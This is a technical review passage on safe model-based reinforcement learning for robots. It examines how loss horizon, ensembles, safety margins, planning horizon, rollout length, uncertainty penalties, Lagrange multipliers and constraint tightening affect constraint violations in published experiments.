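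Lutter and colleagues' comparison of model types suggests that the benefits of probabilistic modeling and multi-step training partly overlap. Probabilistic ensembles of five networks trained on one-step likelihood earned about as much reward as deterministic ensembles of the same size trained on the multi-step loss. They did better than deterministic ensembles trained on the one-step loss.

The probabilistic models needed noise added to their inputs during training. Recorded states obey physical constraints. For example, the sine and cosine of a pole's angle always lie on a circle. In a rollout, small errors push the predicted state off that circle, where the model has no training data and makes arbitrary predictions that a planner can exploit. Training on noisy inputs teaches the model to map such states back to physically possible ones.

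Without input noise, the probabilistic ensemble failed on the ball-in-cup task. With too much noise, reward dropped sharply for both kinds of model. Deterministic models trained on the multi-step loss could earn a high reward without noise, although the tuned versions for the finger and ball-in-cup tasks did include a little. This is probably because the multi-step loss already exposes a model to the accumulating errors in its own predictions, which partly replaces the noise. An experiment on the loss horizon should therefore keep input noise fixed as well as ensemble size.

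Newer systems often change even more components at once. Zhang and colleagues' agent reached its goal in 87% of cases on average, compared with 48% for the best of six other methods. But it also used a new representation of movement, a new measure of distance to the goal and a different way of proposing plans, so the average is weak evidence of how much its disagreement penalty contributed.

### Ensemble size and safety cost

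Recent ablations of ensemble size rarely measure constraint violations. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) compares the returns from ensembles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 dynamics models on four tasks without safety constraints. A single model gives lower returns than the larger ensembles, which show no obvious difference from one another.

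*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports safety for different numbers of dynamics models on a cart-pole task with 25 random seeds. Five networks were enough to keep the agent within its limit throughout learning. With larger ensembles, the agent stayed further below the limit and earned slightly less reward. This is expected under the worst-case rule, because every extra network adds another constraint. With independent errors, the lowest of ten predictions is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, compared with 1.16 for the lowest of five. Changing the ensemble size therefore also changes the effective safety margin.

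The same paper also tested an agent that used the same models but enforced the constraint on the mean model alone. This agent violated the constraint on both simulated tasks that used Gaussian process models, which suggests that how an agent uses an ensemble can matter more for safety than the number of models in it.

Other ablations vary the number of cost critics, networks that estimate future cost. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) used a single dynamics model with an ensemble of critics on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A single critic did worse than several, but very large ensembles did not improve results significantly. The rule for combining the critics had a clearer effect. When the training targets used the lowest cost estimate, the agent underestimated cost and committed dangerous violations. When they used the highest,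 it overestimated cost and performed worse, so the researchers settled on the average of five critics.

Larger critic ensembles have had mixed results in methods without a dynamics model. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) tested 1 to 16 cost critics on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks and found that the agent was already safe with one critic, while larger ensembles gave steadier cost estimates. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), increasing the number of critics to eight helped when the agent had to limit the average cost of its worst 25% of outcomes, but hurt when the limit applied to the worst 50%. That comparison used only four seeds.

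Adding critics can't correct a wrong prediction of where the robot will go, so these results are weak evidence about ensembles of dynamics models. The cart-pole sweep is more relevant, but it covers one simple task and doesn't vary the loss horizon, so it doesn't show whether multi-step training would still reduce violations for an agent that already checks its plans against five models.

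## Constraint violations measured with learned models, and the effect of planning horizon

No published experiment seems to change only the loss horizon and count safety violations. It would not be hard to train the same network on the same data with several loss horizons, give each model to the same planner with the same safety margin, and count the episodes that end in a hazard. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* uses this design, but its tasks have no hazards. Existing safety experiments instead vary the margin, the planner, the planning horizon or the length of simulated rollouts. Several of these choices change the number of violations so much that they could easily hide the effect of a better loss.

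### Planning among hazards from recorded data

Younger's experiments come closest to testing the question, because Younger trained the dynamics model on a multi-step loss. The training data are public recordings of 2,022 episodes of PointGoal1 and 3,442 of PointGoal2, a harder version with ten hazards and ten vases that the robot must also avoid touching. Younger cut each recording off at its first violation, which left 0.88 million and 1.15 million transitions. Most of the recorded behaviour on PointGoal2 was unsafe, and only 329 episodes ran to full length without a violation.

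The model compresses each observation into 32 numbers and predicts how they change, using a single network instead of an ensemble. A separate barrier network estimates the robot's distance in metres to the nearest violation. It trains on the model's predicted states, so it may learn to allow for some of the model's drift. The planner subtracts a safety margin $\epsilon$ from the estimated distance and limits how fast the remaining clearance $h$ may shrink:

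$$h(\hat s_{k+1}) \ge 0.95\, h(\hat s_k), \qquad h(\hat s) = \text{estimated distance} - \epsilon .$$

If a plan starts with $h = 0.5$ metres, $h$ must still be at least 0.30 metres after ten steps. The robot therefore has to slow down as it approaches a hazard instead of braking at the last moment.

Younger used the same models with four planners. The cross-entropy method and MPPI, a similar method that gives higher-scoring samples more weight, rely only on sampling. For ten-step plans, each method draws 65,536 action sequences in each of six rounds. Successive convex programming (SCP) starts from a single plan and improves it by solving a series of simplified problems. SCP+MPPI runs a small MPPI search, then uses SCP to improve the result.

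The main comparison covers both tasks and all margins of at least 0.1 metres, with 240 episodes per planner. SCP+MPPI had a violation rate of 21%, compared with 25% for each sampler and 58% for SCP alone. Its lead over the samplers is not significant, and it disappears when Younger pools all six models trained for ten-step plans. Its lead over SCP alone is far too large to be chance. Those two planners used the same models and margins, so the higher violation rate of SCP alone came from starting the search from a poorer plan.

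A larger search didn't help the samplers either. With 65,536 sequences per round, 128 times as many as in Younger's smaller search, the violation rate on PointGoal1 rose from 18% to 26% for the cross-entropy method and from 23% to 24% for MPPI. The larger search may have found more of the model's optimistic errors, but each rate comes from 120 episodes, so the increases could also be chance.

The safety margin had an even larger effect. On PointGoal1, widening it from zero to 0.5 metres cut SCP+MPPI's violation rate from 57% to 7%. The return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at the widest margin. On PointGoal2, the violation rate fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5 metres, where the average return was negative.

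Crowding is the likely reason for the increase. PointGoal1 places its hazards in a square 3 metres wide. With a margin of 0.5 metres, the circles that the planner must avoid have a total area 1.4 times that of the square, counting overlaps twice. On PointGoal2, which has 20 obstacles in a square 4 metres wide, the ratio is 2.2. Often no plan can satisfy the margin, so the planner takes the plan that violates it least.

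The steady improvement on PointGoal1 seems to be the exception. With five of the six ten-step models, SCP+MPPI was safest at a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, so a wider margin can reduce safety on the easier task too.

Each of these sweeps used a single model, so prediction accuracy stayed the same. A study that compared two losses but retuned the margin for each could therefore report a difference of tens of percentage points caused entirely by the margin. Testing at a single fixed margin isn't quite enough either, because which model is safer can depend on the margin.

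### Violations after a failed safety check

At every step, Younger recorded whether the chosen plan satisfied the clearance condition in the model. When a plan failed the condition, the robot still carried out the plan's first action because the planner had found nothing better. Across the ten-step models, at margins of at least 0.1 metres, 93% to 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps of such a plan.

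Only 2% to 7% of the violations could have happened without any warning in the way prediction error is usually said to cause accidents, with the planner trusting a forecast that wrongly shows a clear path. SCP+MPPI had 12 such violations in 720 episodes, and preventing all of them would have lowered its violation rate by 1.7 percentage points.

A violation followed within ten steps of about one in 30 flagged plans, compared with about one in 2,000 unflagged plans. The flags were therefore informative, which the percentage alone doesn't show, because almost any violation would follow a flag if the planner flagged nearly every plan. The result was similar for MPPI and the cross-entropy method, so it comes from the learned model and barrier network rather than a particular planner.

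However, a plan can be flagged even when the model doesn't predict a collision. The condition also fails if the robot approaches a hazard too quickly or sits still inside the margin. For example, with $h = -0.10$ metres the next value must be at least $-0.095$, so the robot has to move away to meet the condition. That may be why most flagged plans did not lead to a violation.

Earlier forecasting mistakes could still have caused some of the violations that came with a warning. Suppose the model overestimates the width of a gap between two hazards when the robot is 30 steps away. The robot drives in, the model then predicts the hazards correctly, and every plan fails the check. Younger's count would include this as a violation with a warning, although a better long-range forecast would have prevented it. The count covers only the ten steps before each violation, so it can't show how often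 this happened.

The planner may sometimes have missed a safe plan. When a sampler finds no safe sequence, either none exists or it drew too few samples to find one. SCP gives some evidence on this, because if it converges to a plan that still breaks the clearance condition, there is probably no safe plan nearby. As the margin widened from zero to 0.5 metres, the share of steps where this happened rose from 1% to 12% on PointGoal1 and from 0% to 26% on PointGoal2. The largest increase coincided with a rise in violations.

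The easiest improvement may therefore be a better response to the warnings. Younger's agent has no fallback for steps where every plan fails, and the paper proposes using the warning signal to hand control to a fallback controller. A controller that just brakes would be an obvious candidate. If it prevented half of the flagged violations, it would prevent far more violations than perfect forecasts could prevent among the unflagged ones.

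### Longer plans with different models

Younger also compared planning horizons of 10, 20 and 30 steps on PointGoal1, training a separate model for each horizon and fixing the margin at 0.2 metres. Every planner was safer with a longer horizon. On its face this is the best evidence that planning further ahead reduces violations, though Younger says the experiment can't separate the effect of the horizon from that of the model.

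The models differ in more than the length of their training windows, because the weights on later predictions also fall more slowly at longer horizons:

| Planning horizon | Loss horizon | Weight of each step relative to the one before | Average distance predicted in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.90 | 5 steps |
| 20 | 21 | 0.95 | 9 steps |
| 30 | 31 | 0.99 | 15 steps |

The last column gives the weighted average number of steps ahead that each loss concerns. Tripling the planning horizon from ten to 30 steps therefore also roughly triples this average. The reward, value and barrier networks train with the same windows and weights, so they change as well. The robot might have become safer because the planner detected hazards earlier, or because the model's forecasts or the distance estimates improved.

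Chance is another possible cause. Younger trained one model per setting and ran 30 episodes with each planner. SCP+MPPI had a violation in five fewer episodes than MPPI at a horizon of 10, and in one more at a horizon of 30. This is enough data to show that violations became rare, but not to compare the planners at the longer horizons.

A better test could use the existing models. A planner could look 10 steps ahead with the model trained on 31-step windows, and 30 steps ahead with the model trained on 11-step windows. If violations fell mainly as the planning horizon grew, the loss would explain little of the reduction. A drop in violations with longer training windows, even for 10-step plans, would be the first direct evidence for the claim.

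Younger did check how well the models predicted return. At a horizon of 10, the planners overestimated their discounted return by 2.05 to 2.19 on average, and at 30 by 2.41 to 2.56. So the predictions of return were slightly more optimistic at the longer horizon, where the robot was safer. The ten-step figure pools more models and margins, and the value network is optimistic by design, so this difference may not mean much. Still, the accuracy of predicted return is not a good stand-in for safety here.

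### How much of the forecast a robot needs

The planning horizon can matter even with a perfect model. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and plans in steps of 0.05 seconds. It needs half a second, or ten steps, to stop, and travels 25 centimetres in that time.

Even with exact predictions, this robot can enter a hazard if it plans only three steps ahead. When the hazard is 13 centimetres away, the planner can still find a plan that avoids it for the next three steps, but by then it is too late to stop, and the robot ends up more than 10 centimetres inside. Improving the model cannot prevent this, but a 20-centimetre safety margin or a longer horizon can.

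If the robot executes $n$ steps of each plan before it replans, and needs $n_{\text{stop}}$ steps to stop, then a horizon of

$$H \ge n + n_{\text{stop}}$$

is enough to keep it out of a fixed hazard straight ahead. The reason is that any plan that stays clear for that long leaves the robot able to stop when it next plans. With replanning at every step, the robot needs a horizon of 11. If it replans only every five steps, it needs 15.

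For this robot, forecasts more than 11 steps ahead affect its route and arrival time, but not whether it can avoid the hazard in front of it. A lower error at 50 steps therefore does not directly improve safety. Safety depends on the errors at steps 1 to 11, and a long loss horizon can increase the earliest of these, as it did in Li and colleagues' humanoid model.

Other systems need a longer forecast. A walking robot can't freeze in mid-stride without falling over, and a person crossing its path may still collide with it after it has stopped. A car on ice takes a long time to stop. In these cases a violation becomes unavoidable well before it occurs, so long-range accuracy should affect safety more.

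Replanning less often also gives later predictions more influence, because the agent acts on them before it can correct them. Consistent with this, *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* found that models trained on multi-step predictions lost less reward at longer replanning intervals than models trained on one-step predictions, although it did not measure constraint violations in that test. A safety study should therefore report how often the agent replans, and ideally test more than one interval. If the agent replans at every step, the study may find no benefit from a loss that would help an agent that replans less often because its computation is slower.

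SCP+MPPI took between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds per plan at a horizon of 10, and between 2.2 and 3.6 seconds at the longer horizons. A simulator pauses during planning, but a real robot would keep moving. If it had to follow an old plan for a few seconds while computing a new one, $n$ would be large and the robot would lose some of the safety gained from the longer horizon.

### Short plans with a terminal value

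An agent can also avoid long rollouts by learning a terminal value, an estimate of everything that will happen after the end of the plan. For safety it needs a cost version, $\hat Q_c$, which estimates the total future cost from the last predicted state. The predicted cost of a plan is then

$$\hat J_c = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i\, \hat c_{t+i} + \gamma^H\, \hat Q_c(\hat s_{t+H}, a_{t+H}) .$$

The dynamics model's error beyond step $H$ no longer affects the plan directly, but its error at step $H$ does, because $\hat Q_c$ takes the predicted state as input. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a horizon of three, the predicted steps carry only 3% of the total discounted weight, and the terminal value carries the other 97%. An error in $\hat Q_c$ could therefore outweigh any plausible improvement in the dynamics model's predictions.

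SPOWL, Latyshev and colleagues' agent, works this way. Its planner looks three steps ahead, and its dynamics model trains on short multi-step predictions. The planner rejected any plan whose predicted cost exceeded a fixed threshold, and they tested it with and without the terminal cost. Without the terminal cost, the agent tended to detect hazards too late, as in the braking example. It stayed safe only with very small thresholds, which greatly reduced its reward. Latyshev and colleagues note that a threshold of 1 over three steps could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

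Adding the terminal cost let the planner account for costs beyond its horizon but made the safety threshold hard to set. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so $\hat Q_c$ is high everywhere, and a strict threshold rejects almost every plan. The agent then explores very little and learns slowly. A looser threshold lets it learn but sharply increases violations. SPOWL instead uses the policy's own predicted cost as the threshold, so a plan only has to be at least as safe as what the policy would do.

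SPOWL also chooses between planning and the policy at every step, taking the planned action only if its estimated values for reward and cost are both at least as good as those of the policy's action. Planning supplied more than 60% of the actions, but switching did better overall than planning or the policy alone. Planning was particularly useful in PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box and can leave it where it causes trouble later.

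In one ablation, Latyshev and colleagues added a decoder to SPOWL's model, which otherwise predicts only its compressed state, the rewards and the costs. The decoder had to reconstruct the full observation, and they tried three weights on its loss. Safety did not improve, and the reward dropped considerably. An additional prediction target can thus take up capacity without helping the agent avoid hazards. Latyshev and colleagues did not vary the loss horizon.

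They also compared SPOWL with TD-MPC2, the agent it is based on, which ignores safety costs, and with SafeDreamer, an agent that combines planning under a cost limit with a safe policy learned inside a world model. The table gives the average return and safety cost per episode after 5 million training steps:

| Task | TD-MPC2: return / cost | SPOWL: return / cost | SafeDreamer: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
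| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 |

On PointGoal1, SPOWL's safety components cut the cost by a factor of 35 compared with TD-MPC2, while the return fell by only 2%. Both agents use the same basic kind of dynamics model, although the learned models will differ because each agent collects its own training data. A more accurate model probably wouldn't have made TD-MPC2 this safe, because TD-MPC2 has no mechanism for avoiding hazards.

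SafeDreamer's zero-violation results call for more caution. On AntGoal1 it never began learning, because it requires episodes longer than 16 steps and the task can end sooner. An agent that barely moves commits few violations, however good its model is. On CarGoal1 SafeDreamer learned something and finished with no violations, but it averaged about 13 units of cost per 1,000 steps over the whole of training.

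These figures also come from the developers of a competing agent. They gave every agent sensor readings, while SafeDreamer's best-known results use camera images. The table is reasonable evidence that SPOWL works well in this setting, but weaker evidence about what SafeDreamer can do.

### Longer rollouts when training a policy

Policy learners must also choose how far to trust their models. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) varied the length of simulated rollouts while keeping the model's training procedure fixed. Their method, PROCO, learns from recordings that contain no violations. These recordings include states where the robot is still outside a hazard but moving too fast to stop, and an agent that has never seen the collision that follows has no reason to avoid those states.

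PROCO trains an ensemble of dynamics models with the one-step loss. A large language model then writes a cost function from a description of the safety rule. PROCO simulates a fixed number of steps from recorded states under the current policy, with noise added to the actions, and keeps only the rollouts that end in danger. It uses these to train a network that estimates whether a violation is still avoidable. That network guides the training of the policy, which acts without the dynamics models once it is trained.

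Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 12 navigation tasks with the point robot and a car-like robot, and on five velocity tasks, where simulated walking, running and swimming robots must stay below a speed limit. The table shows their results averaged over each group. A score of 1 means a cost of 10 per episode, which they treat as the limit for a safe agent.

| Simulated steps per rollout | Navigation tasks | Velocity tasks | All 17 tasks |
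|---|---|---|---|
| None (no dynamics model) | 1.66 | 0.33 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 6.18 | 0.18 | 4.41 |

One-step model rollouts halved the constraint-violation score compared with using no model. On the navigation tasks, five-step rollouts raised the score to nearly eight times the one-step level, much worse than using no model. The score rose on all 12 of these tasks. On the velocity tasks it hardly changed, and two-step rollouts may have helped slightly. Each result averages only three training runs, and some vary widely. On PointGoal1, for example, five-step rollouts gave a score of 5.19 with a standard deviation of 3.41.

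Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to model accuracy. They think the dynamics are easier to learn in the velocity tasks, and conclude that longer rollouts can improve safety when the model is good enough but should stay short when it isn't. This is probably the clearest evidence among these experiments that prediction error can cause violations.

The comparison is confounded, though, because the velocity tasks also have a simpler cost, which depends only on the robot's speed, while the navigation agents must predict dozens of lidar readings. Longer rollouts also produce more simulated data, and they change the mix of states PROCO learns from, because it discards every rollout without a violation. To isolate the effect of accuracy, one would have to improve the model on a navigation task and repeat the five-step test.

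A multi-step loss would be a natural change to test, because PROCO's models never train on their own predictions but have to run on them for five steps. If retraining with a loss horizon of 5 brought the navigation score back down from 6.18, that would be good evidence that lower long-horizon prediction error reduces constraint violations. If the score stayed high, the problem would more likely lie in the simulated data or in how PROCO uses them.

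Their theory also connects rollout length to stopping time. They prove a lower bound on the danger that PROCO assigns to a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Model error loosens this bound by

$$\gamma^{t^*}\, t^*\, K\, \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ limits the model's error, $K$ is how strongly the expected violation can respond to that error, and $t^*$ is the number of steps until the violation. A more accurate model reduces $\delta$. Labelling states close to a hazard as unsafe reduces $t^*$, because the robot reaches the labelled region sooner and the model has less far to predict.

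PROCO asks the language model for a cautious cost function. One task forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard, and the final function extends this to 0.45 metres as a safety margin. When Xue and colleagues dropped the request for caution, the average score rose from 0.60 to 1.51, a larger increase than when they removed the dynamics model altogether. The margin therefore contributed at least as much to safety as the model did.

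An agent can also adjust the rollout length to suit the model. Zanger and colleagues stop each rollout once the accumulated disagreement within an ensemble reaches a threshold. They tested this on two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, with four training runs each, against fixed schedules that lengthened the rollouts during training from 3 to 15 steps and from 5 to 25. Stopping adaptively gave higher returns and kept the agent closer to its cost limit. With the fixed schedules, the agent's value estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently.

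Adaptive stopping keeps the policy from training on the forecasts that are probably worst, but it doesn't make any individual forecast more accurate. The agent can therefore become safer with no change in the model's test error at any horizon, and two models with the same $E_k$ can lead to different levels of constraint violation if one agent is more selective about which rollouts it uses.

Zanger and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off. Long rollouts accumulate prediction error, while short ones make the agent rely more on a value function that may itself be wrong. The best rollout length depends on how accurate the model and the value function are, so it may differ between models. An experiment that compares two losses at a single rollout length may therefore favour the model better suited to that length.

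Their method also reached good policies with far less total cost than model-free methods. On one four-legged task, it accumulated a cost of 18,000 before reaching a safe policy with a given return, compared with 385,000 to 527,000 for the three alternatives. Most of that reduction came from needing much less experience, since the agent kept to its cost limit slightly less consistently than the alternatives did. The method performed poorly in early tests on Safety Gym, so limiting rollouts by ensemble disagreement was evidently not enough to make the model useful there. Zanger and colleagues attribute the poor performance to hidden parts of the state and strong correlations between the sensor readings.

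## Penalties, multipliers and error bounds

An agent that adjusts its caution until its real constraint cost meets the limit can reach the same cost with a poor model as with an accurate one, but the poor model leads to more violations during learning, a lower return, or both. Similarly, when a controller plans with a valid bound on its prediction error, the designer chooses how often violations may happen, and a more accurate model mainly lets the robot pass closer to hazards. If the bound is wrong, the violation rate again depends on the model's accuracy.

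### An extra charge for uncertainty

Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), the method of Ma and colleagues, adds a charge to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain. The size of the charge comes from the simulation lemma. If the expected future cost from any state lies between 0 and $\beta$, then

$$J_c \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\hat p}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\, D(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

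where $D$ is again the total variation distance between the true and predicted next states. The agent can calculate everything on the right except $D$, which requires the true dynamics. CAP therefore replaces $D$ with an estimate $u$ that should be at least as large. Any policy that keeps this inflated cost within the limit is then safe in the real environment too.

For a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, Ma and colleagues prove that the following choice is large enough with probability at least $1-\delta$:

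$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}} ,$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$. A slightly larger version covers every policy the agent tries during learning.

This penalty is too large to use. The paper's test environment is an 8×8 grid with four actions, or 256 state-action pairs. At 95% confidence, $u$ falls below 1, the largest possible value of $D$, only after 80 visits to a pair. The agent collects 15,000 transitions, an average of about 59 per pair. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 100$, even a policy with no predicted cost would need nearly 80 million visits to every pair it uses before its penalty fit within the cost limit of 0.1 per step.

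In practice CAP uses a rougher estimate and multiplies it by an adjustable scale $\kappa$, so the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\hat p}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le d .$$

On the grid, $u$ is $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$. For a simulated robot, it is the largest standard deviation that any of five networks predicts for the next state. For camera images, it is the disagreement among five networks that predict one step ahead. All three estimates are for single steps, so a lower error at 50 steps would not directly reduce the penalty.

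After each episode, CAP compares the measured cost $C_t$ with the limit and adjusts the scale:

$$\kappa_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \kappa_t + \alpha\,(C_t - d)\big).$$

The penalty grows if the agent exceeded the limit and shrinks if it stayed below, in which case the agent takes more risk. Ma and colleagues describe this as proportional-integral control, although the rule as written has only the integral part. The penalty scale $\kappa$ settles only when it reaches zero or the measured cost equals the limit.

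### Costs and returns with CAP

The grid experiment ran 30 rounds of data collection and replanning on each of 100 random grids. About 10 of the 30 policies exceeded the limit during learning without a penalty, compared with none under the adaptive penalty. By the end of training the two agents were almost the same, with costs of 0.097 and 0.098 and returns of 0.50 and 0.49.

The agent did not use the penalty from Ma and colleagues' theorem, so they are too generous in treating its count of zero violations as confirmation of the theorem. In their appendix, they also suggest that CAP's first policies may have unusually high returns because they break the limit, which is hard to reconcile with that count.

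They also tested CAP on two harder tasks. In the first, the half-cheetah earns reward for running fast but must keep its speed to half that of an unconstrained expert, which gives a cost limit of 152. In the second, a car drives around a random track using images from above. Every step in which a wheel skids adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is zero. The table compares the adaptive scale with fixed ones and with a planner that ignores cost. Violations are episodes over the limit, out of 100 for the half-cheetah and 200 for the car.

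| Penalty scale | Half-cheetah: return | Cost | Violations | Car: return | Cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| No constraint | 2,331 | 344 | 79 | 40.3 | 202 | 194 |

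On the half-cheetah, a fixed scale of 1 was slightly safer than the adaptive scale but left a quarter of the allowed cost unused and earned 25% less reward. The adaptive agent used most of that quarter but had one or two violations.

The rule has a weakness in the car task, where measured cost can't be negative and the limit is zero, so $\kappa$ can rise but never fall. A series of early skids therefore makes the agent permanently more cautious, even after the model has improved. CAP still skidded in almost half of its episodes.

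The comparison with model-free agents mostly reflects how much experience each agent needed. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, and FOCOPS, which corrects each policy update to respect the constraint, trained on the half-cheetah for a million steps, ten times as many as CAP. PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of 1,437 and a constraint cost of 151 after 108 violations, and FOCOPS reached a return of 1,591 and a constraint cost of 160 after 203 violations. After only 100,000 steps, neither had violated the constraint, because neither could yet run fast enough to do so. On the track, PPO-Lagrangian learned to stand still.

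Ma and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy independently of the penalty, so their results show how much the agent's caution matters but not how much a better loss would add.

### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier puts a price on cost itself. The agent maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C_t - d)\big),$$

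so $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that it will give up to avoid one unit of cost. The update has the same form as CAP's. When the measured cost exceeds the limit, the price rises until the agent finds the risky behaviour too expensive.

For example, suppose one route earns 30 points at a cost of 40, another earns 20 points at a cost of 10, and the limit on average cost is 25. The agent prefers the second route once the multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3. Near that value, it may switch back and forth, taking each route half the time. Its average cost then meets the limit, but half its episodes have a cost of 40.

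If the model misses a hazard and predicts no cost on a route, raising $\lambda$ makes no difference, because $\lambda$ multiplies a predicted cost of zero. Raising $\kappa$ can still deter the agent if the model is uncertain about that route. If the model is wrong but confident, neither correction helps, unless a larger penalty happens to drive the agent away for some other reason.

A multiplier updated from real costs can still steer the policy badly, because the policy update usually relies on an estimate of cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested cost critics in agents without a dynamics model, comparing their estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 real episodes of the same policy. The critics consistently underestimated cost, both in a multiplier method and in a method that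 limits each policy update directly.

They attribute this to the same selection effect that misleads planners, since an agent over its limit looks for actions with a low estimated cost. The error then carries into later estimates, which build on earlier ones. Gao and colleagues counter the bias by storing recent unsafe states and adding cost to states that resemble them, which reduced violations considerably. The same selection could happen when an agent minimises cost inside a learned dynamics model, but they did not test that.

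### Equal cost from unequal models

A constructed example shows how feedback can hide a difference in accuracy. A robot passes one hazard per episode, with an initial planned clearance of 30 centimetres. Its clearance error is normally distributed, as in the earlier examples. The designer accepts 5 violations per 100 episodes. After every 100 episodes, the robot adds 1 centimetre to its planned clearance for each violation above 5, or removes 1 centimetre for each violation below 5.

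| Model | Violations in first 100 episodes | Violations above target, all rounds | Final planned clearance | Final real clearance (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, standard deviation 0.2 m | 7 | 3 | 0.33 m | 0.33 m |
| Optimistic by 0.3 m, standard deviation 0.2 m | 50 | 33 | 0.63 m | 0.33 m |
| Unbiased, standard deviation 0.4 m | 23 | 36 | 0.66 m | 0.66 m |

All three robots end up with the same 5% violation rate. The third column gives net excess violations, counting rounds below target as negative. It always equals the number of centimetres added, because each centimetre corresponds to one excess violation.

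Feedback completely removes the optimistic model's bias, so the robot using it has 33 extra accidents but loses no return in the long run. Feedback can't remove the third model's wide spread, so that robot has to stay twice as far from hazards as the first. If every 10 centimetres of real clearance reduces return by 1 point out of 20, the third robot's final return is 13.4, compared with 16.7 for the other two.

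An experiment that compared these models only by their final violation rate would find no difference. It would also need to report violations during learning and the final return. The example also assumes that the robot can have accidents and learn from them. An agent that learns from a fixed log gets no feedback until deployment, and in some systems even one accident is unacceptable.

### Constraint tightening

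When accidents are unacceptable, the controller can leave room for error, which engineers call constraint tightening. *State space models vs. multi-step predictors in predictive control* (Köhler, Wabersich and colleagues, 2022) explains this method for linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the calculations are nearly exact.

Let the constraint be $g^\top s \le 1$, where the vector $g$ picks out a combination of state variables. With $g$ selecting position, for instance, the constraint keeps the robot on the near side of a wall at 1 metre. Noise can always push the robot past the wall, so the controller imposes a chance constraint at every step $j$ of the plan:

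$$\Pr\big[g^\top s_j \le 1\big] \ge q .$$

If the controller knows the dynamics, the future state has a normal distribution with mean $\bar s_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$. The chance constraint is then equivalent to an ordinary constraint on the mean:

$$g^\top \bar s_j \;\le\; 1 - c_q\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma_j\,g} .$$

For $q = 0.95$, $c_q$ is 1.645. If the predicted position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the planned path must stay at least 16.45 centimetres from the wall.

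The 95% guarantee applies to each step, not to the whole episode. If the errors at 20 steps were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 64%. Without assuming independence, the controller would need $q = 0.99999$ and a margin of 43 centimetres to guarantee that at most 1% of 1,000-step episodes contain a violation.

A controller that has estimated the dynamics from data must leave further room for errors in its coefficients. For a direct predictor, which has a separate linear map for each step $j$, Köhler and colleagues derive

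$$g^\top \bar s_j \;\le\; 1 \;-\; c_{\tilde q}\,\bar\sigma_j \;-\; \rho_j\,\big\lVert \Sigma_{\theta,j}^{1/2}\,(z_j\otimes g)\big\rVert .$$

Here $\bar\sigma_j$ is an upper bound on the standard deviation due to noise. The vector $z_j$ contains the starting state and the first $j$ actions, and $\Sigma_{\theta,j}$ is the covariance of the estimated coefficients. The factor $\rho_j$ sets the size of a region that contains the true coefficients with a chosen probability. Because the region may not contain them, the controller uses a required probability $\tilde q$ slightly higher than $q$.

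More data shrinks the last term by making the coefficients more precise, but it hardly affects the noise term. The 16-centimetre margin would remain even if the dynamics were known perfectly.

### Direct and chained uncertainty

This calculation is much harder for a model that chains one-step predictions. Each step multiplies by the model's coefficients again, so the forecast depends on them nonlinearly, and finding the exact worst case is generally intractable. Controllers usually compute a tube instead. The controller encloses all possible next states in a simple shape such as an ellipsoid, pushes that shape through the model, and encloses the result in another simple shape. Each enclosure includes some states that the system can't reach.

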